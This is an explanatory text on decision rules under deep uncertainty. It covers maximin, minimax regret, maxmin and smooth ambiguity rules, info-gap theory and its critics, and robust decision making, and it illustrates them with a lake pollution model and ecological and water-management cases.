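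The moderate plan has payoffs of −6, 8 and 8 at the low, middle and high thresholds, and a second plan has payoffs of 8, −6 and −6. Neither plan's payoff differs between the middle and high thresholds, so the town can merge those two into a single state. Each plan then yields 8 in one state and −6 in the other, so the town should be indifferent between them. It should be equally indifferent if the second plan's payoffs are reordered to −6, −6 and 8. But the reordered plan is never better than the moderate one and is worse at the middle threshold. A town that also insists on preferring a plan that is never worse and sometimes better therefore contradicts itself. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson independently turned the same conflict into an impossibility theorem.

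Maximin also has this problem, since it ranks those two plans equally. Minimax regret avoids it by comparing the plans at each threshold, which gives the second plan a regret of 14 at the middle threshold. However, minimax regret has a different weakness.

### When an unwanted plan changes the choice

If the town deletes the heavy plan from the table, the best payoff at a high threshold falls from 20 to 8. The cautious plan's largest regret drops from 18 to 6, while the moderate plan's drops only from 12 to 8. The town now chooses the cautious plan, although the payoffs of the two remaining plans haven't changed.

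This lets people manipulate the result. A developer who wants the moderate load can get it by proposing the heavy one, even if nobody would vote for that. If the town compares the plans two at a time, cautious beats moderate, moderate beats heavy, and heavy beats cautious, so whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the outcome. The mathematician John Milnor compared decision rules by the axioms they satisfy in *Games Against Nature* (1951). One widely used axiom is that adding a plan should not reverse the order of the existing ones, and minimax regret violates it.

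Defenders can reply that regret is about missed opportunities, which depend on what was available. If a cautious town's lake turns out to be sturdy, the town has given up 18 if the heavy plan was available, but only 6 if it wasn't. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends the rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. Voters will probably compare the result with the alternatives the council turned down. Defenders can also avoid the circle by applying the rule once to the full list of options.

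That answer is persuasive if the list contains every feasible plan and nothing else. But the developer can still propose a feasible but unpopular plan. Analysts who use regret to test policies for the lake, as in robust decision making, therefore have to justify their list of alternatives as well as their model.

### Ellsberg's urns and the use of several probabilities

The town may know too little to settle on one probability distribution but enough to rule out many. Maximin and minimax regret don't use this partial knowledge, but two later rules do. The case for those rules begins with Ellsberg's experiment on known and unknown probabilities.

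Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, describe an experiment with two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. The first holds 50 of each, and nobody tells the subject the mix in the second. The subject wins $100 by correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn at random. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn.

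No single probability for the second urn fits these choices. Someone who would rather bet on black from the first urn must think black has less than a 50 percent chance in the second. The same reasoning applies to red, but the two chances have to add up to 100 percent. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that many reasonable people don't want to follow the standard axioms in such cases, and called their behaviour "deliberate and orderly". This makes it harder to dismiss their choices as careless mistakes, though it doesn't prove them right.

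Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that the subject considers a whole set of probabilities and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set. If the second urn could hold anywhere from 40 to 60 black balls, a bet on either colour has an expected value of at least $40, compared with $50 for the first urn. This rule is called maxmin expected utility. For a set C of probability distributions, the value of a plan is

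the minimum, over every p in C, of the plan's expected utility under p

The town could apply the rule to the opinions of two advisers. The first assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to the low, middle and high thresholds, and the second assigns 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Plan | Expected utility, first adviser | Expected utility, second adviser | Lower of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious load | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
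| Moderate load | 5.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Heavy load | 8.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 4.0 |

The moderate plan has the best minimum. If a third adviser gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the moderate plan's minimum would drop to 1 and the town would choose the cautious plan. If the set included every possible distribution, the rule would be the same as maximin.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person follows this rule exactly when the person's preferences satisfy five axioms, two of which are distinctive. Under the first, someone who is indifferent between betting on red and on black from the second urn should like a coin toss between the two bets at least as much, because the toss is a hedge that gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The second weakens the usual independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option never changes which of the two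 a person prefers. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option is a sure thing, since mixing with an uncertain option might hedge one of the two and not the other.

The theorem derives the set of probabilities from a person's choices. It gives the town no method for choosing which advisers to believe, and one extreme adviser can determine the result.

Smooth ambiguity aversion, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, reduces the influence of the extreme adviser. The town gives each adviser i a weight mᵢ and chooses the plan with the highest value of

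Σ mᵢ g(EUᵢ)

Here EUᵢ is the plan's expected utility according to adviser i, and g is a curve that flattens as it rises, so a bad result under one adviser counts for more than an equally good result under another. With equal weights and no curvature, the heavy plan scores 4.0 and the moderate plan 3.8, so the town chooses the heavy plan. With g(x) = −e^(−0.1x), the heavy plan is as good as a guaranteed utility of 3.1 and the moderate plan is as good as a guaranteed 3.7, so the town switches to the moderate plan. As the curvature increases, the result approaches that of maxmin expected utility.

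This rule needs more inputs than the others. A town that can assign weights to its advisers could average their probabilities and maximise expected utility, and its only reason not to would be a dislike of ambiguity for its own sake. That dislike may also make little difference. In a climate model with a tipping point of unknown probability, Lemoine and Traeger (2016) found in *Ambiguous tipping points* that aversion to ambiguity raised the best carbon tax only slightly.

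### How wrong the estimate can be

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim set out in a 2001 book, starts from a best estimate and a goal. It ranks plans by how wrong the estimate could be before each plan might miss the goal. This is a form of satisficing, which means seeking a good enough outcome instead of the best one.

Suppose the town wants a clear lake and its best estimate of the threshold is 0.6. A load of 0.20 brings the phosphorus concentration to 0.375, so the lake stays clear unless the true threshold is at least 0.225 below the estimate. A load of 0.35 brings the concentration to 0.5625, which reduces that margin to 0.0375. But if the town also needs a load of at least 0.30 to keep its farms in business, a load of 0.20 fails even if the estimate is exactly right. The acceptable load with the largest margin is then 0.30, which leaves a margin of 0.1. Making the goal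 more demanding never increases the margin and usually reduces it.

In *Robust decision-making under severe uncertainty for conservation management* (2005), Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues applied the method to the Sumatran rhino. They considered four possible causes of its decline and estimated the chance that a population would survive for 30 years under each of three interventions. Their best estimates were 19.5 percent with captive breeding, 14 percent with a new reserve and 9.5 percent with moving animals elsewhere.

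The team then let every probability and survival estimate be wrong by up to the same fraction. Captive breeding remained the best choice for small errors, but a new reserve did better once the errors could be large. The ranking changed because captive breeding's advantage depended mainly on one estimate, a 90 percent chance of survival if poaching was the problem. If the problem was chance events in a tiny population, which the team thought most likely, captive breeding gave a 1 percent chance of survival and a new reserve gave 9 percent.

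An actual decision analysis in 1987 had favoured captive breeding. Conservationists tried it, but rhino numbers did not increase, and capturing wild animals harmed at least some populations. Regan and colleagues acknowledge that wrong probabilities in the 1987 analysis are only one possible explanation for this outcome. They chose many of their own figures for illustration, so their example shows how the ranking can change but is weak evidence that a reserve would have worked.

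### The dispute over info-gap theory

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap theory in Australia since the end of 2006. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, he calls it a "voodoo decision theory". People use it because they think their estimate may be no better than a wild guess, yet they measure a plan's robustness by searching outwards from that estimate. They stop at the first failure, so they learn nothing about the rest of the range.

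Suppose one restoration plan works if the threshold is anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and another works if it is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, except between 0.65 and 0.67. With an estimate of 0.6, the first plan tolerates an error of 0.1 and the second an error of only 0.05, so info-gap theory favours the first. But the second plan works across almost all of the range from 0.3 to 0.9, and the first across only a third. If the estimate were 0.4 and exactly right, the first plan would fail. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, calls it incautious to measure robustness to severe uncertainty by the distance from an estimate to the nearest failure.

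Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, replied that asking how wrong a model can be before a plan fails is useful precisely when nobody knows the largest possible error. An analyst can be confident in a plan that tolerates a large error, even if the estimate is far off, and learns not to rely on one that tolerates only a small error. Ben-Haim added that maximin requires a meaningful worst case, which may not exist when people understand a system poorly.

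The reply works for a plan that tolerates very large errors, but the town still has to decide what counts as large. Ben-Haim leaves that to the analyst, who can hardly judge it without some idea of how wrong the estimate might be. The reply also doesn't help with the two restoration plans, where the plan that tolerates smaller errors is the better bet unless the town has reason to trust its estimate.

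The measure is easier to interpret in familiar units. *Assessing ecosystem vulnerability under severe uncertainty of global climate change* (Yoshikawa, Koide and colleagues, 2023) calculates how far the temperature in 42 Japanese forests could differ from the best projection for 2031–2050 before too many tree species disappeared. It assumes that a species dies out of a forest once the average temperature leaves the range in which the species now grows. If three quarters of the canopy species had to survive, the forests could tolerate an error of 1.45°C on average, but the most fragile could tolerate only 0.1°C. A forest manager can compare those figures with the spread of climate projections, which provides some of the outside information that Sniedovich says the theory lacks.

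Gasche, Mahévas and Marchal (2013), in *Supporting Fisheries Management by Means of Complex Models*, accepted the objection. They studied sole and plaice in the eastern English Channel and noted that fisheries often miss their management goals even under the best estimates. The measured robustness is then tiny, even if the goals could be met under many other plausible values. They instead chose a range of values in advance and searched all of it. Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, advised ecologists not to adopt info-gap theory as a default.

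Sniedovich also argues that info-gap theory is maximin under another name. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) supports this by proving that, under mild conditions, the info-gap choice coincides with maximin over a set of probabilities that grows with the allowed error. In practice, the town using maxmin expected utility specifies the set and learns the best result it can guarantee on average, whereas with info-gap theory it specifies the result and learns how large the set can be with that result still guaranteed.

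### Bounded probabilities and the Swedish crayfish

Setting bounds in advance can produce useful advice even when the bounds are wide. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman, 2021) applies this approach to a real choice among interventions. In November 2012, marbled crayfish were found in Sweden. The species reproduces by cloning, competes with native crayfish and can bring them new diseases. Trial fishing the next summer caught none, but experts estimated that it had only a 10 to 50 percent chance of detecting any that remained.

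The team let the initial probability that crayfish were still present range from 10 to 90 percent. At the pessimistic end of both ranges, a fruitless search lowers that probability only from 90 to 89 percent. An expert scored six options on ecological harm, how long the harm would last, feasibility and cost. The expert could not say exactly how much each criterion mattered, so the team used bounds for the weights too. Each option then had a range of expected utilities, and the team discarded any option whose highest value was below another's lowest.

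| Option | Chance of eradicating any crayfish present | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing except inform the public | 0 | Kept |
| Fish out individual crayfish | 5–25% | Kept, with the best worst case |
| Drain the water and remove crayfish by hand | 30–50% | Kept |
| Drain, dredge and sieve | 40–70% | Discarded in a closer comparison |
| Drain and use a degradable biocide | 100% | Discarded |
| Drain, raise the pH and remove crayfish by hand | 70–80% | Discarded |

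For the closer comparison, the team fixed the probabilities of presence and detection at each extreme in turn, so that it judged all the options under the same beliefs. The managers had done nothing, and nobody had reported another marbled crayfish in Sweden by the time of the study. Sahlin and colleagues conclude that doing nothing was defensible but fishing would have been better.

Much of this result follows from the expert's scores. Compared with leaving crayfish in the water, the expert scored the biocide one point better on each of the two ecological measures, three points worse on feasibility and two points worse on cost. With the expert's weights, doing nothing beats the biocide even if crayfish are certainly present, so the uncertainty about their presence did not affect that choice. Fishing scored the same as doing nothing on every measure, including cost, and had some chance of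 success, so it was bound to come out ahead. If the expert had scored fishing one point lower on feasibility, doing nothing would have had the better worst case.

Doing nothing stayed on the list only because its range of expected utilities overlapped with that of fishing, even though fishing was better for every set of beliefs and weights. A stricter test, such as the first step of the philosopher Isaac Levi's two-step rule, would have removed doing nothing, because no probability within the bounds makes it the best option.

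## Robust decision making as a test of policies against many futures

Maximin, minimax regret and the other rules in the previous section are ways to choose from a finished list of plans. In robust decision making, analysts instead take a proposed plan, simulate it under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then try to improve the plan and test it again, aiming for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many states of the world. Researchers at RAND developed the method around 2000 for decisions in which people cannot agree on a forecast.

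### Finding out where a plan fails

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making as running the analysis backward. In a conventional study, experts first agree on a forecast and then look for the plan that best suits it. People who dislike the plan can attack the forecast, and the plan may fail badly if the forecast is wrong.

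Robust decision making has four steps. The people involved first set out their goals, the plans they are considering and what they do not know. Analysts then simulate each plan in many states of the world and search the results for what the failures have in common. Finally, everyone compares what it would cost to avoid those failures, and if no plan is acceptable, they design a new one and start again.

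The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California, went through these steps with RAND's help. Its 2005 plan relied on 75 percent more groundwater and seven times as much recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND simulated the plan in 200 states of the world, with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and the agency's success in carrying out its projects. The agency counted the plan as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original estimate. The plan failed in 120 of the 200 states.

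The analysts varied six uncertain quantities, but high costs depended on a combination of three. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10 percent, the share of rain soaking into the aquifers had to drop by at least 3 percent, and climate change had to reduce imports more than expected. If any one of these did not happen, the plan usually worked.

The agency could then look for changes that dealt with this combination. Reviewing the plan every five years, and correcting it if supply fell too far behind demand, cut the number of failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also included more recycling and storage of surplus water from wet years, and this version failed in 25 states. Adding every available improvement would have prevented nearly all the failures, but the agency judged that too hard to carry out. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis won over even some customers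 who doubted climate change, though this is the developers' account of their own work.

### How scenario discovery picks out the conditions

Scenario discovery is the search for a short description of the states in which a plan fails. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), analysts usually use one of two general-purpose algorithms. One, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), treats the simulations as points in a box with one dimension for each uncertain quantity. It cuts a thin slice off one side of the box, choosing the slice that most raises the share of failures among the remaining points, and then repeats.

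Suppose the town proposes a load of 0.34 and is unsure about three features of its lake. The threshold could be 0.3, 0.4 and so on up to 0.9. The share of phosphorus that stays in the lake from one year to the next could be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, and the sediment's yearly release could be 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35. Combining these values gives 84 states of the world. If the natural inflow is 0.1 every year, the lake tips in 42 of them.

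| States that remain in the box | Number of states | Lake tips in | Share that tip | Share of all 42 failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 84 | 42 | 50% | 100% |
| Threshold 0.8 or lower | 72 | 42 | 58% | 100% |
| Threshold 0.7 or lower | 60 | 42 | 70% | 100% |
| Threshold 0.6 or lower | 48 | 39 | 81% | 93% |
| Threshold 0.5 or lower | 36 | 33 | 92% | 79% |
| Threshold 0.5 or lower, and at least 0.2 of the phosphorus stays | 27 | 27 | 100% | 64% |

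The table omits the sediment's release because the release affects only whether a cloudy lake can recover, not whether a clear lake tips. Residents who disagree about the release can therefore still agree on where this plan is vulnerable.

The analyst has to decide when to stop cutting. Nearly all the failures have a threshold of 0.6 or lower, but the plan works in about a fifth of the states with such a threshold. The description in the last row fits only failures but leaves out more than a third of them. No box can match the failures exactly, because the highest threshold at which the lake tips rises gradually with the share of phosphorus that stays.

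Thin slices are usually better, but with them the algorithm sometimes trims the end of a range that has no real effect, which adds a spurious condition to the description. The other common algorithm, CART, sorts the simulations into a decision tree using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the threshold is below 0.55. The analyst can simplify the tree by removing branches.

Because low thresholds cause the failures, the town might try a load of 0.19. The lake then tips in 18 states instead of 42. In all 18, the threshold is 0.3, or it is 0.4 and at least 0.3 of the phosphorus stays in the lake. The town gives up 0.15 of load every year to prevent the other 24 failures, and the residents cannot learn from the simulations whether that is worth it.

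### An optimistic and a cautious policy for the same lake

Lempert and Collins used the abrupt version of the lake model to compare maximising expected utility, a precautionary approach and three forms of robust choice. Their town follows a policy with three settings: a starting load, the most the load may rise in one year, and a safety margin S. Each year the town raises the load by the permitted step until it reaches a target, and cuts it if it is above the target. While the lake is clear,

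target load = (1 − B) × estimated threshold − b − S × ω

where B is the share of phosphorus that stays, b is the average natural inflow and ω is the standard deviation of that inflow. With S at zero, the target would bring the lake exactly to the estimated threshold. Each additional unit of S lowers the load by one standard deviation of the inflow. If the lake turns cloudy, the town instead aims for a load low enough to bring the concentration back below the estimated threshold the next year. It also revises its estimate of the threshold each year as observations come in.

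The ENGS 199.20 course exercise reconstructs two of these policies, but its results are approximate. The course's author found errors in the published parameter list, could not fully reproduce the original results, and estimated the cautious policy's settings from a figure.

| | Optimistic policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting load | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Largest yearly increase | 0.027 | 0.01 |
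| Safety margin S | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| Score if the threshold is 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 |
| Score if the threshold is 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 |

Each score is the present value of a century of gains and losses, discounted at 3 percent and averaged over 100 simulations. The optimistic policy is the best one for a town that fully trusts the forecast, which centres the threshold on 0.8. If that estimate did not change, the load under this policy would rise to about 0.43 in five years. Under the cautious policy, it would take 30 years to reach about 0.31.

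If the true threshold is 0.3, the optimistic policy ruins the lake almost at once. Its load of 0.31 raises the phosphorus concentration from 0.125 to about 0.435 in the first year, before the town can learn much. A lake with such a low threshold cannot then recover at any load. A full century of cloudy water would lower the score by about 325, so the policy's score of −310.8 is close to a total loss.

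Under the cautious policy, the lake must also turn cloudy in some simulations, because the policy's loads are so small that only cloudy years could have brought its score down to −17.4. If the threshold is 0.9, the town earns about half as much under this policy as it could have.

### Three ways to call a policy robust

One of Lempert and Collins's criteria is to give up some performance under the best forecast in return for depending less on it. They combine two averages of regret, one calculated with the best-estimate probabilities and the other with the worst case:

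weighted regret = z × regret under the best estimate + (1 − z) × regret in the worst case

Here z is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the town trusts its forecast. The course exercise simplifies this by using a threshold of 0.9 for the best estimate and 0.3 for the worst case. The optimistic policy then has regrets of 0 and 293.4, and the cautious policy has regrets of 8.0 and 0. The two policies tie when

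z/(1 − z) = 293.4/8.0 ≈ 37

The town should therefore choose the optimistic policy only if it thinks the forecast is at least 37 times as likely to be right as wrong, a probability of about 97 percent.

This calculation still involves probabilities. With the two cases fixed in this way, it ranks the policies exactly as expected utility would if the town assigned probability z to a threshold of 0.9 and probability 1 − z to a threshold of 0.3. The practical advantage is that residents who disagree about z may still agree that it is below 97 percent. If their estimates fall on both sides of 97 percent, the calculation shows them what they disagree about but does not settle the disagreement.

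The second criterion is satisficing over a wide range of futures. Lempert and Collins count a regret of up to 12 as acceptable, a cut-off the course exercise calls arbitrary. In the reconstruction, the optimistic policy meets this standard when the threshold is 0.6 or higher, and the cautious policy meets it at all seven thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9.

The third criterion is keeping options open. As Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) explain in *Tough enough?*, a version of it is older than robust decision making. In 1972 the operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta scored a first decision by the share of acceptable long-term plans it leaves available. If the town would accept any of ten long-term plans and a building permit rules out four, the permit scores 0.6. A low starting load does well on this kind of measure because the town can still raise it later.

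Lempert and Collins found that all three criteria lead to similar policies. Much of this agreement probably arises because one possible loss in the lake problem is far larger than anything else at stake, so a policy that avoids it tends to do well by any of the criteria. They could easily lead to different policies in a problem with several losses of similar size.

They also concluded that a robust policy may be preferable when the uncertainty is deep enough and the town has enough policies to choose from. A town whose evidence supports its forecast at odds better than 37 to 1 would do better with the optimistic policy. The method's developers accept this and recommend ordinary optimisation when the risks are well understood.

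The best choice depends on how many policies the town considers. Suppose it finds a third policy with a regret of 3 at a threshold of 0.9 and 30 at a threshold of 0.3. This policy has the lowest weighted regret at any odds between about 6 to 1 and 88 to 1. The town would now need odds of 88 to 1 in favour of its forecast, instead of 37 to 1, before the optimistic policy became the best choice. If the only alternative to the optimistic policy is an extremely cautious one, choosing robustness leads to more regret when the forecast is right, so the case for optimising is stronger.

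### A lake with five objectives

A single score for each policy can hide disagreements among residents. Singh and colleagues therefore gave an imaginary town five objectives: high expected utility over the century, high utility in the first year, high utility in the last 50 years, low average phosphorus, and high reliability, defined as the share of years across all simulations in which phosphorus stays below the critical level. The town sets a new phosphorus load every five years, so a policy is a list of 20 loads.

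The team used a smooth lake model in which reducing the load alone could not reverse a collapse. They generated one policy by maximising utility with no uncertainty, and another by maximising expected utility with random natural inflows. A search over all five objectives produced 399 more policies, none of which could be improved on one objective without doing worse on another.

The team first tested all 401 policies in 10,000 baseline states drawn from a single distribution of natural inflows. The policy that ignored uncertainty had a reliability of 11 percent, presumably because it left too little room for natural phosphorus. The expected-utility policy reached 98 percent, and the 399 others reached 99 to 100 percent.

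The team then defined robustness as the share of states in which a policy met three standards. The lake had to be reliable at least 99 percent of the time, phosphorus had to stay under a limit, and utility had to be at least half of what the expected-utility policy achieved. The expected-utility policy was 0 percent robust even in the baseline, because its reliability was one percentage point too low. The policy with the least phosphorus was also 0 percent robust, because it allowed too little economic activity.

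To represent deep uncertainty, the team used nine distributions of natural inflows, with three averages and three spreads. Each distribution supplied 10,000 states, for a total of 90,000. Under the expected-utility policy, the lake turned cloudy in 30,000 of them, always within the first 20 years. Under a compromise policy, chosen for its balance among the five objectives, it turned cloudy in only 2. The compromise policy had a lower expected utility, about 62 percent of the way from the lowest to the highest among the 399 policies, while the expected-utility policy was slightly above the top of that range.

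The policy failed in exactly the 30,000 states with the highest average inflow, whatever the spread. These made up a third of the states because the team used that average in three of the nine distributions. The 33 percent failure rate therefore does not estimate the chance of a collapse. If only one distribution in ten had such a high average, the same policy would have failed in 10 percent of the states.

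The comparison is also somewhat unfair to expected utility. The policy that maximized it was best for the baseline distribution, and a town that took higher inflows seriously could have included them in its probabilities and chosen lower loads. But the team also found the compromise policy using only the baseline, and it still withstood the higher inflows. Considering several objectives had led the team to a policy with more room for error.

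Some policies close to the compromise were much less robust, so a town could not assume that a small adjustment would be safe. Because the team searched only in the baseline, it could also have missed policies that are mediocre there but do well in other states of the world. Robust optimisation searches across many states from the start, and *Comparing many-objective robust decision making and multi-objective robust optimization* compares the two methods on the lake problem. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they used policies that do not respond to new information and treated the lake model as known. Their test therefore shows how the policies perform when inflows are uncertain, but not when the threshold is uncertain.

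### How the analyst's choices affect the answer

The result of a robustness test depends on which states the analyst includes. In the course exercise, the optimistic policy has acceptable regret at four of the seven thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9. If the analyst had included only the five thresholds from 0.5 upwards, the policy would have had acceptable regret at four of them.

Choosing a range is still often better than choosing a single value. In 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, two government bodies concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND varied that payment from zero to full compensation and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost every level above zero.

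Analysts can also look for states that they left out. In a 2000 study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, described by Mogensen and Thorstad, Robalino and Lempert could not simulate every combination of assumptions, so they selected 1,611. Finally, they searched the full range for counterexamples to their advice. Analysts can find a harmful combination of known quantities this way, but not a process that the model omits, such as the disease that killed the Caribbean sea urchins.

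The pass mark can matter even more than the range. In the previous section, the plan with the cautious load had payoffs of 2, 2 and 2, the plan with the moderate load had −6, 8 and 8, and the plan with the heavy load had −10, −8 and 20. The table shows the number of thresholds at which each plan passes.

| Pass mark | Cautious load | Moderate load | Heavy load | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
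| Payoff of at least 0 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Cautious |
| Payoff of at least 5 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Moderate |
| Payoff of at least 10 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Heavy |
| Regret of at most 12 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Moderate |
| Regret of at most 6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Cautious |

Any of the three plans can be the most robust, depending on the pass mark. Singh and colleagues tightened one of their own standards, the phosphorus limit, partway through because every policy had met the original limit. They treat such revisions as a normal part of the method, since people often do not know what to insist on until they have seen what is possible. But someone who already favours a policy could keep adjusting the pass mark until that policy ranks as the most robust.

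One safeguard is to show how the choice changes with the standard. According to Singh and colleagues, *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) maps the trade-off between two goals by varying the weight on each, so that people can choose a compromise after seeing the results.

Pass marks based on regret also depend on which policies are compared, as minimax regret does. The cautious policy in the course exercise has no regret at a threshold of 0.3, because it beats the only alternative. But a third policy, adding no phosphorus, would keep the lake clear and score zero. Including it raises the cautious policy's regret at a threshold of 0.3 to 17.4, above the limit of 12. The no-phosphorus policy also fails, with a regret of 15.2 at a threshold of 0.9. None of the three policies now passes at every threshold, so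 the town would have to look for a better one.

### A norm of rational choice or a practical aid

If robust satisficing, choosing the policy that is good enough in the most states of the world, can be manipulated in these ways, it matters what kind of rule it is meant to be. Mogensen and Thorstad distinguish between a norm, which specifies what makes a choice rational, and a practical aid, which people can use because it tends to give good results. A practical aid needs a record of success, and they argue that robust decision making is too new to have one, particularly for policies whose effects will take generations to appear. Evidence that traditional forecasts fail is not enough, because it would support many alternatives equally well. They conclude that the rule's appeal must come from an intuition about rational choice.

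A policy can be best under the town's favourite probabilities and disastrous under others that fit the evidence equally well. Mogensen and Thorstad think the same concern counts against maxmin expected utility, which lets the most pessimistic adviser decide. A town that counts how many advisers find each plan acceptable also gives the moderate ones a say.

But if the town favours the policy that passes at the most thresholds, it in effect treats every threshold on its list as equally likely. Rosenhead and colleagues acknowledged that their measure amounts to this. With equal weights, the optimistic policy's four passes out of seven amount to a 57 percent chance of success, which is the kind of number that deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out.

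A similar difficulty arises if the town counts advisers or probability distributions instead of thresholds. If one of the distributions is correct, the town can again use the weights to average them and maximise expected utility. A defender can reply that no single distribution is correct, because vague evidence justifies only a vague opinion, which the whole set represents. The weights would then not be probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this reply possible, but point out that the method's supporters often call the probabilities "unknown", which implies that correct probabilities exist. The reply also does not help when the town counts thresholds, since exactly one of them is the true threshold.

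A separate objection is that the economist Herbert Simon proposed satisficing as a way to end a search, because looking for a better option takes time and effort, but people using robust decision making often compare policies they already have. Suppose two plans both keep the lake clear in enough states, but one also allows more farming in every state. A town that wants only a good enough plan could choose the worse one. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robustness as a minimum requirement, then choosing among the policies that meet it on other grounds, such as ruling out plans that are worse in every state.

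They also offer a positive argument for satisficing, based on voting. Suppose each probability distribution votes for its favourite plan, and 60 percent favour removing fish from a cloudy lake while 40 percent favour dredging. If someone splits fish removal into a spring plan and an autumn plan, and each gets 30 percent, dredging wins. This cannot happen if each distribution approves every plan it rates good enough, because both versions of fish removal can then receive the full 60 percent.

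The argument works only if the pass mark is fixed. If the pass mark is based on regret, adding a policy can still change which of the others are acceptable, as the no-pollution policy did. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend an absolute standard, contrary to the usual practice in robust decision making. They add that an unavoidable catastrophe is still a catastrophe, even though every policy would then have zero regret. Regret may suit politicians who have to justify their decisions, but an absolute standard seems the better choice for a lake that might be lost permanently, because residents care more about whether the water is clear than about how their council's policy compares with the alternatives.

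Mogensen and Thorstad do not claim to have established robust satisficing as a norm, even with a fixed pass mark. Approval voting may be better than voting for a single favourite, but other voting methods that need no pass mark might be better still.

The case for robust decision making as a practical aid is stronger, because it does not depend on the final count. The California water agency learned which three conditions would ruin its plan, and that information would have been useful whatever rule it used to choose a new one. The method's developers wrote in 2006 that it "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few important trade-offs. They also said that experiments were needed to find out whether it leads to better decisions. In 2015 Singh and colleagues still knew of no formal study of whether showing people such trade-offs changes what they decide.

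## Policies that respond to monitoring, from lakes to fisheries

Every policy that Singh and colleagues tested fixed the loads for the next hundred years, so the town would have kept to them even while the lake turned cloudy. A town that measures its lake each year can instead adopt a rule, such as cutting the load whenever phosphorus rises. The rule can make up for a wrong forecast, as long as the measurements are good enough and the town acts in time. Much of the practical experience with such rules comes from fisheries, where managers have used them for decades.

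### Searching for a rule instead of a schedule

In direct policy search, a computer looks for a good rule rather than a good schedule. Quinn, Reed and Keller (2017), in *Direct policy search for robust multi-objective management*, applied it to the lake. Their rule takes in last year's phosphorus concentration X and gives this year's load. In code that Kwakkel (2017) published to replicate the study, the rule is

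load = w × (|X − c₁|/r₁)³ + (1 − w) × (|X − c₂|/r₂)³

except that the load can never be below 0.01 or above 0.1. The five numbers w, c₁, c₂, r₁ and r₂ determine how sharply the town reacts and at what concentration.

The computer tries many sets of these numbers. For each set, it simulates a century of the lake under 100 random sequences of natural inflow and records the peak phosphorus, the economic benefit, the share of years below the critical level and how often the load changes abruptly. It then varies and recombines the most promising sets and tests them again. A schedule for the same century would need a separate number for every year, which makes the search much harder. Quinn and colleagues found that the rules offered better and more robust compromises than fixed schedules and took far less computing. *Evaluation of the parameterization-simulation-optimization approach for the control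 of reservoir systems* (Koutsoyiannis and Economou, 2003) had described a similar reduction in computing for reservoirs, where a simple rule with a few parameters replaces a long list of water releases.

A worked example shows where the robustness comes from. The lake in the code follows a yearly version of the smooth equation, on a different scale from the earlier examples. Each year it loses 42 percent of its phosphorus, and the sediment returns X²/(1 + X²). If c₁ and c₂ are both 0.5 and r₁ and r₂ are both 1, the town may add 0.1 to a lake with no phosphorus, 0.027 when the concentration is 0.2, and only the minimum of 0.01 when it is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Above that range the permitted load rises again, which could make sense if the lake can no longer be saved.

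If the natural inflow is 0.02 a year, the lake settles at a concentration of about 0.2 and the town adds 0.026. A schedule with that load would do equally well. But if the inflow is 0.03, the schedule tips the lake, which can absorb only about 0.046 a year in total. Under the rule, the town cuts its load to 0.016 as the phosphorus rises, and the lake stays clear at about 0.25. With an inflow of 0.05, the highest average in the code, the lake tips even if the town adds nothing.

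Few towns could change their pollution limits every year, so Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, added a rule that the town applies only once a decade. They tested all the policies in the same 10,000 states of the world. Higher scores below mean that a group of policies offers a better range of compromises among four goals.

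| How the analysts searched for policies | Fixed schedule | Rule applied every ten years | Rule applied every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one state of the world | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.153 |
| In five states, one at a time | 0.064 | 0.142 | 0.216 |
| For robustness across 50 states | 0.058 | 0.122 | 0.190 |

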